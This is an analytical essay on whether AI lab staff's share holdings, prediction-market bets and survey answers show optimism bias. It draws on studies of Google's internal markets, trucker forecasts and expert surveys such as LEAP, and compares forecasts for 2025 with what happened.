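Babenko and Sen attribute the conflict with Benartzi's result partly to the size of the discount and to the use of 401(k) plans for retirement savings. They also note that Benartzi had only one year of data, but Huberman and Sengmueller had more than one year and found no prediction either. Heavy 401(k) holdings may even be a bad sign. BenefitsPRO (2013), a trade publication, describes research by the investment firm Morningstar in which companies with above-average allocations of employer stock tended to do worse than their peers the next year.

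Ordinary employees can know things about their company that the market doesn't, but whether their investments reflect this knowledge depends on the kind of decision they are making. For AI companies, the closest equivalent to a stock purchase plan would be a decision about the company's near future that staff make often and deliberately.

Not buying is harder to interpret. Purchase plans offer discounted shares that employees can often sell at once, so even pessimists can make an almost certain profit. Babenko and Sen's *Money Left on the Table* (2014) puts the average employee's potential gain at $3,079 a year, yet only 30% took part. Those who did were more educated, more familiar with shares and less short of money, so the other 70% weren't necessarily pessimistic about their employer.

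### Holdings have fallen since Enron

American workers now keep much less of their 401(k) savings in their employer's stock. Employer stock made up 19% of 401(k) assets in 1999 and about 5% at the end of 2023, according to ICI's *401(k) Plan Asset Allocation, Account Balances, and Loan Activity in 2023* (2026). Vanguard found that among people whose plans offer company stock, the share with more than a fifth of their account in it fell from 24% in 2016 to 10% in 2025.

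Applying the formula to these averages would give expected excess returns that fell from about 9% to just over 2% a year. Americans' opinion of their employers seems unlikely to have fallen that far. ICI, the trade association for investment funds, suggests that a 2006 law explains some of the decline. The law limited how long employers could make workers keep stock the employers had contributed, and required regular reminders about diversification. Employers have also increasingly directed new members into target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds that becomes safer as retirement approaches. These funds grew from 8% of assets in 2007 to 42% in 2023.

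### What AI lab staff do with their shares

AI lab staff get some of their pay in shares, so they start with a large holding that they never chose to buy. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, they can usually sell only in a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares at a set price.

CNBC reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, about 64% of the $10.3 billion OpenAI had authorised. One person told CNBC that people inside the company saw the low take-up as a vote of confidence in its future.

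The total from an employee share sale doesn't show how many people sold nothing and how many sold all they could. Some may have kept their shares for tax reasons or because they never got round to selling, and some sellers presumably wanted money for a house. Limits on sales make these choices even harder to interpret. The Information reported in May 2025 that Anthropic would let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. Under those limits, someone who wanted to sell everything would still have kept at least 80%.

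The formula gives implausibly high answers for people in this position. If an employee has 80% of their wealth in a lab's shares, and the shares have a volatility of 60%, the implied expected excess return is 0.8 × 3 × 0.36, or 86% a year. The employee needn't expect such a return, because they may have kept the shares only for lack of a way to sell them. Even after the lab lists on a stock exchange, staff usually have to wait about six months before they can sell.

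Some staff also plan to give their shares away. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth and that other staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. A donor may sell early because a charity needs the money now, or keep the shares, hoping to give more later.

Even if employees chose their investments freely, their choices would reveal little about whether they think AI is safe. Suppose an employee expects the lab's shares to triple and an index fund to gain 50% over the same period, unless AI causes a catastrophe that makes both worthless. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, each dollar in the lab's shares has an expected value of $2.97, and each dollar in the fund $1.49. If the chance is 30%, the figures are $2.10 and $1.05. The lab's shares are worth twice as much as the fund in both cases, so fear of catastrophe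 gives the employee no reason to prefer the fund.

People who fear very powerful AI may still hold a lot of stock in the company building it, because they may expect AI companies to earn a great deal of money. A programmer who expects AI to take over programming could sensibly hold AI shares as insurance, since the shares would gain value as the programmer's wages fell. This partly reverses the usual argument against owning the employer's stock.

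Share sales could reveal more about dangers that would hurt only one company, such as a safety failure that led to lawsuits or a ban on its products. If staff at one lab sold far more than usual shortly before such a failure became public, the sales would resemble the weak share buying that Babenko and Sen found before companies corrected their accounts. But they needed several years of data from hundreds of companies to detect that pattern, and there are only a few leading AI labs, whose staff may get one or two chances a year to sell.

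## Google's internal prediction markets and the effect of time on the job

Employees' bets in a company prediction market are better evidence of what they believe than their shareholdings are. Employees trade contracts on specific events at work, and within weeks or months everyone can see who was right.

A simple contract pays one unit of play money if a product launches by the end of the quarter, and nothing otherwise. An employee who thinks the launch is 60% likely should buy at any price below 0.60, and a colleague who thinks it is 30% likely should sell at any price above 0.30. Their trades move the price until neither wants to trade more, so one can read a price of 0.46 as a forecast of roughly 46%. People who trade more have more influence on the price, so it isn't exactly the average of employees' beliefs.

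In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and a materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Their 2013 draft of the same title identifies Firm X as Koch Industries.

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Main subjects | Launches, user numbers, product quality, industry news | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
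| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Contracts | 1,116 | 149 | 4,278 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |

Google let all its employees trade, while the other two companies invited only staff with relevant expertise. Google's traders exchanged their winnings for raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter, or $25 to $100 per active trader. Cowgill worked at Google until 2009 and helped create its markets, so this research on employee optimism has an affiliated author, though its main finding isn't favorable to the company.

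### The markets forecast better than the experts

Ford employs experts to forecast its weekly sales. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared 78 of these forecasts, covering six vehicle models over 13 weeks, with the market's forecasts from just before the experts issued theirs. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical miss was about 14% smaller. The p-value was 0.104, which means a difference this large would appear about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. The experts' forecasts also contained information that the market's lacked, so combining the two would have done better than either alone.

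When each market opened at Google, an expert, often a product manager, divided the possible outcomes into ranges they considered equally likely. The market's mean squared error was 27% lower than the expert's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But these experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's, whose forecasts guided production.

Ford's and Google's experts were employees too, so these results don't show that insiders forecast better than outsiders. The results also come from questions about sales and user numbers, where the markets showed little optimism. No similar expert forecast existed for the questions on which Google's staff were most biased.

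### Google's staff were too hopeful about deadlines

To measure optimism, the researchers first decided which outcome of each question was best for the company. They then compared the price of the contract on that outcome with how often it paid out:

optimism = average price − share of contracts that paid out

In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) could rank the outcomes by how good they were for Google in 157 of the company's 270 questions. In questions with two possible answers, the answer that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true only 20% of the time, so the staff were 26 points too optimistic. These averages are taken over trades, so busier markets count for more. Across all 157 questions, contracts on the best outcome were overpriced by about 10 points relative to contracts on a neutral one. Weighting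 trades by size reduces this figure to about 4 points, which could be chance. People who bet more were apparently less optimistic.

Nearly all the optimism concerned things that Google's employees controlled. On the same scale, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on finishing projects on time were overpriced by 24 points. Contracts on demand for Google's products were overpriced by only 4 points, which could easily be chance, and contracts on good news from outside the company were underpriced by 11 points. Firm X's traders, who bet almost entirely on outside events such as unemployment and oil prices, showed no overall optimism.

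This pattern counts against the explanation that Google simply hired optimistic people, who should have been hopeful about outside news too. It fits affiliation optimism better, but it also fits the ordinary tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, which self-employed people also have. For an AI lab, it suggests that staff may predict the industry's pace more reliably than whether their own next model or safety measure will be ready on time.

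Bad luck could also produce these numbers, if Google's projects went worse than anyone could reasonably have expected. Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely because Google's share price more than tripled during the period and rose fastest in 2005, when the optimism was greatest. But a company can prosper while its projects run late, so the share price doesn't fully rule out bad luck.

Ford's markets on new car features may also have been too optimistic. Employees bet on whether focus groups would like features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, and the contracts were overpriced by 11 points on average. But the optimistic bet at Ford was always to buy a contract, so the overpricing may instead reflect some people's preference for buying over selling. The published paper reports an optimism bias only at Google.

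Prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website, so employees might also have bet on their own deadlines to impress their managers, which would be a reporting effect. But they bet so heavily against one goal, hiring a senior executive, that a manager told a company meeting he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google had missed that goal for six quarters in a row, and met it in the next.

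### Good days on the stock market made staff more hopeful

Google's employees became more optimistic about their projects when the company's share price rose. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that when the share price rose 2%, contracts on good outcomes were priced 3 to 4 points higher, mainly on the following day. The effect then disappeared. Genuine good news about the company would have kept the prices up, so employees' better mood is the likelier cause.

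*Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, a separate study of Google's staff by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, used a job satisfaction survey that the company sent out in daily batches over three weeks in September 2006. People who answered on days when the shares had risen were slightly more satisfied, and the effect was larger for those Google had granted more shares and options. We would expect this if money causes some of the bias, though Google didn't hand out the grants at random.

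The effect on satisfaction was only about a hundredth of a standard deviation for an employee with average grants, but the effect on bets was large enough to matter. If AI lab staff react similarly, they could look several points more confident in a survey taken the day after a record funding round than in the same survey a week later.

### New hires were more optimistic, but only slightly

Newer employees took the optimistic side of bets more often. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the two people in each trade. Their estimate implies that on a question with two answers, an employee who joined a year after their trading partner would take the optimistic side about 52% of the time, or about 55% if they joined three years after. The gap was widest on questions about deadlines and about demand for Google's products.

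Most of these recruits had come straight from university and may not have known that a company deadline is often a goal rather than a forecast. Google advised its teams to set targets they would meet only 65% of the time, so a newcomer who expected every target to be met would have been 35 percentage points too optimistic. An experienced engineer who moves from one AI lab to another has already learned this, so the Google result may not apply to them.

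The newcomers earned about the same returns as their colleagues, so they weren't worse forecasters overall. They were more likely to sell contracts, which was generally profitable because Google's traders tended to pay too much. Giving newcomers' answers less weight on every question would therefore discount good forecasts. Correcting for their optimism about deadlines would be more accurate.

People working on a project also seemed to bet optimistically on it, but there were too few of them to be sure. The evidence is clearer for their friends, whom Google had identified through a survey. Together, team members and friends made 10% of the trades. Experienced engineers at the head office were less optimistic and made more money. They presumably knew a lot about how Google's projects tend to go and didn't have their own reputations at stake in each one. An outsider who wants to know whether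 a lab's new safety system will work might do better to ask engineers on a neighbouring team than the people building it.

Opinions also spread between people who sat close together. Google moved its US employees to new desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could check whether neighbours agreed because they talked or because the company had seated similar people together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current and recent neighbours, but not clearly those of people they would sit near three months later. So working somewhere changes what people believe, although neighbours can pass on doubts as easily as enthusiasm.

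### The optimism faded, but it may not have gone

At the start of Google's markets, contracts on the best outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the published paper's statement that the markets' pricing errors had disappeared by the end.

In the yearly figures from Cowgill and colleagues, optimism fell from 21 points in 2005 to 3 in 2006, then rose to 9 in 2007. Neither of the later figures is clearly different from zero, but the 2007 figure is based on only 44 questions. Its 95% range runs from about −4 to 22, so optimism in 2007 could have been as large as in 2005.

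Google's first market closed after its founders left. In 2020 some employees started another, called Gleangen. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) report in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that it attracted over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, and they describe its forecasts on the first 200 probability questions as fairly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* assesses their graph less favorably, and the Google employees its author spoke to had seen no sign that executives used the forecasts much.

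The graph couldn't have revealed optimism anyway, because it groups forecasts by probability and shows how often the events happened, without separating good news from bad. Suppose a market's forecast is 50% for each of ten good events, of which four happen, and ten bad events, of which six happen. Ten of the twenty events happened, so the market looks perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts were 10 percentage points too high for the good events and 10 points too low for the bad ones.

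Neither market covered everything that mattered to Google. Hal Varian, then the company's chief economist, explained in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten that a bet on something like a secret acquisition could make everyone who saw the price an insider under securities law. An AI lab would have the same difficulty with bets on its most sensitive safety tests. Some managers also dislike the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which senior management had a market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project.

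### Did people learn, or did the optimists leave?

Optimism could have faded at Google because employees learned from their mistakes, bad traders stopped trading, or disappointed optimists left the company. The reason matters for AI labs because, if people learn, a long-serving employee's forecast deserves more trust than their first-year forecast did. If optimists leave instead, the remaining staff are more accurate as a group even though nobody has improved.

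Bad traders were more likely than good ones to drop out of Google's markets, but only slightly. Just 36% of all traders came back the next quarter. After allowing for how much each had traded, a trader who had doubled their play money was about 6 percentage points more likely to return than one who had broken even.

The evidence that individuals learned is mixed. Traders with high past returns bet against optimism. Those who had made more trades were better at avoiding other pricing errors, but didn't clearly bet against optimism. These comparisons are between different people, and a successful trader may have been good from the start. Showing learning would require comparing each trader's later bets with their earlier ones.

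Comparing people by hiring date can't settle the question either, since departures distort the comparison and Google may have recruited a different kind of person each year. Its workforce grew from 5,680 to 10,674 during 2006, so at least 47% of the staff at the end of that year had joined within the past year. This many newcomers should have made the markets more optimistic, which suggests that something other than changes in the workforce reduced the bias.

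Truck drivers provide better evidence on learning. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, asked 895 newly trained drivers at a large US company to predict every week how many miles they would drive the following week. The company paid the drivers by the mile, and the researchers promised never to show it the drivers' answers. At first the drivers overestimated by about 500 miles, or 25% of what they drove. After 100 weeks their predictions were still 150 to 200 miles too high. If the error shrank by a constant percentage each week, it halved about every 65 weeks.

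The pattern was similar among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, so the improvement wasn't just a result of bad forecasters leaving. Optimistic drivers were less likely to quit, so departures tended to make the remaining group more optimistic. Each extra 100 miles in a driver's forecast was associated with a 6% lower chance of quitting. By that estimate, a driver who expected to cover 500 miles more than an equally productive colleague would be about a quarter less likely to quit in any given week.

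At a second trucking company, Hoffman and Burks offered randomly chosen drivers up to $10 or $50 a week for accurate forecasts. Neither amount had a clear effect on their optimism, so most of the drivers probably believed what they said. The employer had little reason to correct them, since the researchers estimate that removing the drivers' overconfidence would substantially reduce its profits by making more of them quit.

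The drivers forecast their own output, not their employer's success, and only 28% answered in a typical week. Still, they had unusually good conditions for learning, with a clear result every week and no manager reading their answers. Forecasts of human-level AI get no such feedback, so they should improve much more slowly with time on the job, if at all.

Longer-serving employees also differ from newer ones in more than experience. In Google's satisfaction survey, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that people who had joined later were happier and more sensitive to the share price, although their share grants tended to be smaller. At an AI lab, the earliest employees may have the most experience and the most money at stake, and they may also have believed in AI most strongly when they joined. A single survey, such as Anthropic's in August 2026, can't separate these effects even if it records when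 each person was hired. Separating them would take repeated surveys of the same people, including those who leave.

### What former staff can add

Former employees know the company from the inside and can often speak more freely because they no longer need its salary or its managers' approval. But some still own shares, and some have joined or started a rival.

People who disagree with a company are more likely to leave it, so former staff overrepresent its critics. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 think its safety work is inadequate. In one year, 20% of these critics and 5% of the other employees leave, which is 40 people from each group. Critics then make up 50% of the former staff, compared with 20% of the original workforce and 17% of those who remain. If half of the departed critics speak in public but only a tenth of the other leavers do, the public hears from 20 critics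 and 4 others, so 83% of the former staff who speak are critics.

The lab could correct the first distortion if it knew how likely each group was to leave. One in five critics left, so each critic among the leavers would count as five original employees. One in twenty of the others left, so each of those leavers would count as twenty. The 80 leavers would then represent the original 200 critics and 800 others. To find those rates, the lab would need a confidential survey, taken before anyone left, whose answers could be linked to later departures.

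Selection is much less of a problem for testimony about facts. One former employee with a document can establish that the lab skipped a safety test before a release, even if most of their satisfied colleagues stayed. The former employee's memory may still be selective. Hoffman and Burks describe a study in which store managers who had performed poorly tended to remember doing better than they had. A researcher who resigned in protest might similarly remember giving clearer warnings than they did.

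Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because a lab may replace its best model within months. Someone who left a year ago can describe how the lab handled an alarming test result at the time, but has no inside knowledge of how dangerous its current model is.

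## What surveys of AI researchers show when split by employer

Former employees are too few and too unrepresentative to measure the affiliation gap. It is better to ask company staff, academics and other experts the same questions. Recent surveys that did this found little difference between people who work at AI companies and other AI experts. This is only weak evidence against a strong company bias about AI's progress, because very few employees of the leading labs answered.

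Karger and colleagues surveyed AI company staff alongside four other groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of a monthly survey called LEAP. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two surveys of people who publish AI research. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, ran a much smaller survey of people working on long-term AI risk.

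| Survey | Date | Respondents from AI companies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | 2021 | A few safety researchers, including some at OpenAI | 44 of about 117 people |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 and 2023 | A minority of 738 and 2,778 authors | 17% and 15% |
| Murphy and colleagues | From June 2025 | 76, including 20 at five leading companies | 57 of 1,640 people on the industry list |
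| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 27 | 30 of about 2,200 people |

LEAP has more industry respondents than the 57 who came from its industry list because some people it recruited as academics turned out to work at companies.

### Company staff and economists

Karger and colleagues recruited staff from the companies with the largest or best-scoring models and from AI start-ups that had raised at least $500 million. About 1.4% of the research and engineering staff they invited finished the survey, and three of those 30 didn't meet the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is less than many lab engineers earn, so the people who accepted were probably unusually interested in forecasting. Staff at companies that build tools on other firms' models also qualified, though they may never have used an unreleased model.

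The main results group the 27 company staff with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". On average, these 52 people gave a 16.1% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it 14.0% and superforecasters 12.6%. The public gave it 18.1%, more than the AI experts did.

The company staff's own average depends on what the policy researchers said. If the policy researchers' average was *p*, then

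company staff's average = (52 × 16.1 − 25 × *p*) / 27

If the policy researchers agreed with the economists, the company staff averaged 18.0%, about the same as the public. The company staff averaged 21.7% if the policy researchers averaged 10%, but only 12.5% if they averaged 20%. The combined figure therefore can't show whether company staff expected faster progress than other people.

The groups did differ in how they explained their forecasts of productivity growth. Company staff and superforecasters mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists and policy researchers did. People simply promoting their product would be unlikely to bring that up.

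The groups differed most about long-run economic growth. Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the rapid scenario and forecast annual US growth around 2050. The median AI expert said 5.3% and the median economist said 3.5%. Since both groups were imagining the same AI systems, knowledge of unreleased models can't easily explain this gap. AI experts may overrate what their technology will do for the economy, or economists may rely too much on the history of weaker technologies.

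Even here, the AI experts disagreed more with each other than with the economists, so you can predict little about someone's growth forecast from the fact that they work on AI. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10.0%, so at least a quarter of them expected less growth than the median economist.

In February 2026, LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the same survey. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast for growth around 2050 was 6.0% among industry and policy staff, 5.5% among computer scientists, most of whom are academics, and 4.0% among economists. Because the computer scientists were much closer to the industry and policy staff, the results suggest that the disagreement is mainly between people who work on AI and people who study the economy, and depends less on who employs them.

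### Company staff and academics

LEAP is better suited to comparing company staff with academics, because its questions are about AI itself and it has more participants from both groups. Its first three rounds included 76 industry staff, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive about $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes give company staff some reason to say what they believe, though not much on questions about 2040.

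Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. They concluded that the groups' forecasts did not differ noticeably, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than other experts.

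The result also changes how to read Anthropic's August 2026 survey, in which far more staff than US adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In LEAP, experts from all backgrounds expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Much of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public may therefore be a gap between AI experts and everyone else, which would exist even if the experts worked at universities. To isolate the effect of working at a lab, one should compare its staff with academics in the same field.

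But LEAP could easily have missed a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a standard test needs the true difference to be at least about

2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. On the question about working hours, the middle half of experts answered between 9% and 30%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With 76 people in each group, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 7 points. Comparing only the 20 people at the five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia) with the 76 computer scientists would raise it to about 11.

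Combining those 20 people with the rest of the industry makes any effect of working at a leading lab harder to detect. Suppose they forecast 20 points higher than academics did, and the other 56 industry staff forecast the same as academics. The industry average would then be only about 5 points higher, and the test would probably not detect that difference. So LEAP's finding is compatible with a large affiliation gap at the leading labs, where inside information and affiliation bias should both be strongest.

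### Who doesn't answer

Staff of the leading labs made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded, so they were about 40% as likely to respond as other invitees. They may be busier, need the money less, or worry about revealing something confidential.

Murphy and colleagues gave each lab employee's answer more weight in their overall averages, which raised the group's share to 16% of the total. They left the comparisons between groups unweighted. Weighting works if the lab staff who answer have the same views as their colleagues who don't. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees expect very fast progress, and 4% of these enthusiasts answer a survey, compared with 2% of their colleagues. The respondents would be 16 enthusiasts and 12 others, so enthusiasts would make up 57% of the lab's respondents but 40% of its staff. Giving the lab's answers twice the weight would also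 double the influence of this error.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI risk, were twice as common among LEAP's respondents as among the people invited. Reducing their weight to match their share of the people invited did not meaningfully change the overall results. This suggests that their overrepresentation did not skew the results much, but researchers can only adjust for traits they have recorded.

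To check non-response in more detail, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered their 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, so both kinds of survey tend to miss people who are hard to recruit because they are in demand.

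This shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the survey's average forecast. Suppose they made up 30% of the people who didn't answer, and so about 18% of those who did. With a 15% response rate, they would be about 28% of everyone invited. If they expected human-level AI 10 years sooner than academics, the average forecast from a representative sample would have been about one year earlier. The shortage is a bigger problem for comparisons by employer, because it leaves fewer industry answers to compare.

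### A disputed question about the panel's own opinion

Many readers misunderstood the question behind one of LEAP's best-known results. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues at first reported these figures as the chances that experts gave to each scenario.

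Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

A numerical example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, they expect 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The share they should predict is

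0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

This is almost exactly the panel's average answer, although the panellist's probability is less than half as large. The institute that runs LEAP accepted the objection and by early December 2025 had changed the report to describe the figures as predicted shares of panellists.

Bouchard also argued that the slowest scenario involved too much progress, leaving no suitable option for someone who expected AI to stall. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

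Murphy's reply shows that a sceptic could still answer the question sensibly. But the descriptions may still have made fast progress seem normal and pulled everyone's answers upward. Giving some panellists a version with a slower option would test this.

The question can also hide disagreement, which is a problem for measuring the affiliation gap. A lab researcher may think rapid progress is 60% likely but predict that only 30% of the panel will choose it, because they expect the panel to be sceptical. A professor who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely may also say 30%, because they expect the panel to be easily impressed. But this was only one of the 14 questions that Murphy and colleagues used to compare the groups, so their finding of small differences doesn't depend on it.

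### Older surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team tested whether traits it had looked up, including whether respondents worked in industry or academia, were associated with their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. Most had no statistically significant association. One exception was that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected such machines 11 years sooner than everyone else.

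Time in the field had no significant effect either. This is some evidence against the idea that people become more optimistic about AI the longer they work on it, but each group had only 36 to 65 people. Time in the field can also differ from time at a company, since a professor with 20 years' experience may have joined a lab last month.

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than any of these traits did. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the forecast event to reach certain levels, such as 50%, and asked the other half how likely the event was by certain years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. If a company surveyed its staff with one version and a university surveyed its professors with the other, the two groups could seem to disagree by 17 years even if they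 had identical beliefs.

These surveys give much less reason to suspect a large bias than the older predictions that AI Impacts collected, in which researchers working on human-level AI were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. One likely reason is that the older predictions had all been published, and people with striking views are more likely to publish them. A survey also reaches people who would never have volunteered a date.

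### OpenAI and MIRI

Bensinger's 2021 survey found a much larger difference between organisations. One of its two questions was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was about 0.21 among respondents from OpenAI and 0.8 among those from MIRI.

Affiliation could bias the answers from both OpenAI and MIRI. People at a company that builds AI have reasons to think it can be made safe. MIRI became known for arguing that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic by default, so it attracts people who already believe this, and an employee who stopped believing it might find it hard to stay. The survey can't show which group is closer to the truth, and the truth needn't lie between their views.

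The averages also come from very few people. Bensinger received 44 answers in total, from several organisations. If five of them had come from OpenAI, a sixth answer of 0.9 would have raised its average from 0.21 to about 0.33. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers had also left a few months earlier to found Anthropic. If they were more worried than the colleagues who stayed, their departure would have lowered OpenAI's average without anyone changing their mind.

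One advantage of the survey over the larger ones is that everyone invited worked on long-term AI risk, so it compared people in similar jobs at different organisations. The difference between OpenAI and MIRI therefore can't come simply from comparing OpenAI's engineers with MIRI's safety researchers.

### Executives, engineers and safety researchers

The best-known forecasts from AI companies come from their chief executives, who don't necessarily speak for their staff. Murphy and colleagues collected several such statements from 2025. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected human-level AI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might take five to ten years, possibly closer to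 five.

LEAP's experts expected much slower change. For example, their median forecast was that US white-collar jobs would grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei had said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the executives' statements and the panel's questions aren't directly comparable. The executives spoke publicly, using their own words and definitions, while running companies that need investors. Their statements therefore can't show how much their views differ from those of their own engineers, who might give similar dates if asked the same question. The financial motive also can't fully explain the executives' forecasts, because Hassabis has much the same motive as Amodei and gave a date several years later.

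More recent LEAP results suggest that people can be hopeful about AI without working in it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of AI experts and 42.0% of the public. The superforecasters' median forecast for when most of the panel would agree that human-level AI exists was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' median of 2050. The experts may have been less hopeful than the superforecasters because their group includes policy researchers who study what could go wrong.

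The same problem arises within a lab. LEAP groups people by field, so researchers who make models more capable and colleagues who look for dangerous behaviour all count as industry staff. If the first group is too hopeful and the second too worried, their average could match the academics' even though both groups are biased.

Grace and colleagues asked people how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes and were less likely to expect extremely good ones. Thinking about the subject may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. The survey didn't compare safety and capabilities staff, but if they differ in the same way, a lab's average answer will depend partly on how many of its safety staff respond.

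### Questions about the industry and about one's own lab

The questions in these surveys were mostly about AI as a whole, and employees of rival labs have nearly the same stake in that. An engineer at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind both benefit if AI advances quickly, whichever company is ahead. None of the four surveys reports how staff rated their own employer's models or safety work against a rival's. That comparison is needed to separate loyalty to a company from optimism about the industry.

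This omission matters a great deal if lab staff resemble the traders in Google's prediction markets, who were overoptimistic mainly about their own projects. Lab staff could then agree with academics about how much of the economy AI will affect by 2030 and still badly overrate the safety tests their own team designed.

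## Whose AI forecasts have proved closer to what happened

Enough forecasts have now come due to start comparing the accuracy of AI company staff and other experts. Most people underestimated AI progress, so those who predicted fast progress, including lab executives, have often been closer to what happened. There is much less evidence that working at a lab makes someone a better forecaster, partly because published scores rarely separate forecasters by employer.

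### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI helped compare their forecasts with the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They therefore shared the labs' expectation of fast progress, whether or not they worked at a lab.

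| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
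| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecaster predicted about 95% of the actual improvement on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench, but overestimated the improvement on SWE-Bench Verified by 77%. Even though this group expected fast progress, its median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks.

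Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct total of $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

People who correct for a company's incentives can correct too much, and some respondents seem to have been too suspicious of the labs. Many expected labs to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but labs were less reluctant than these respondents expected. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the median respondent had given a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks similar suspicion may explain a small part of that error.

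Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the seven questions in the table, 77% of these ranges contained the result, which is close to perfect calibration. On revenue, only 58% did.

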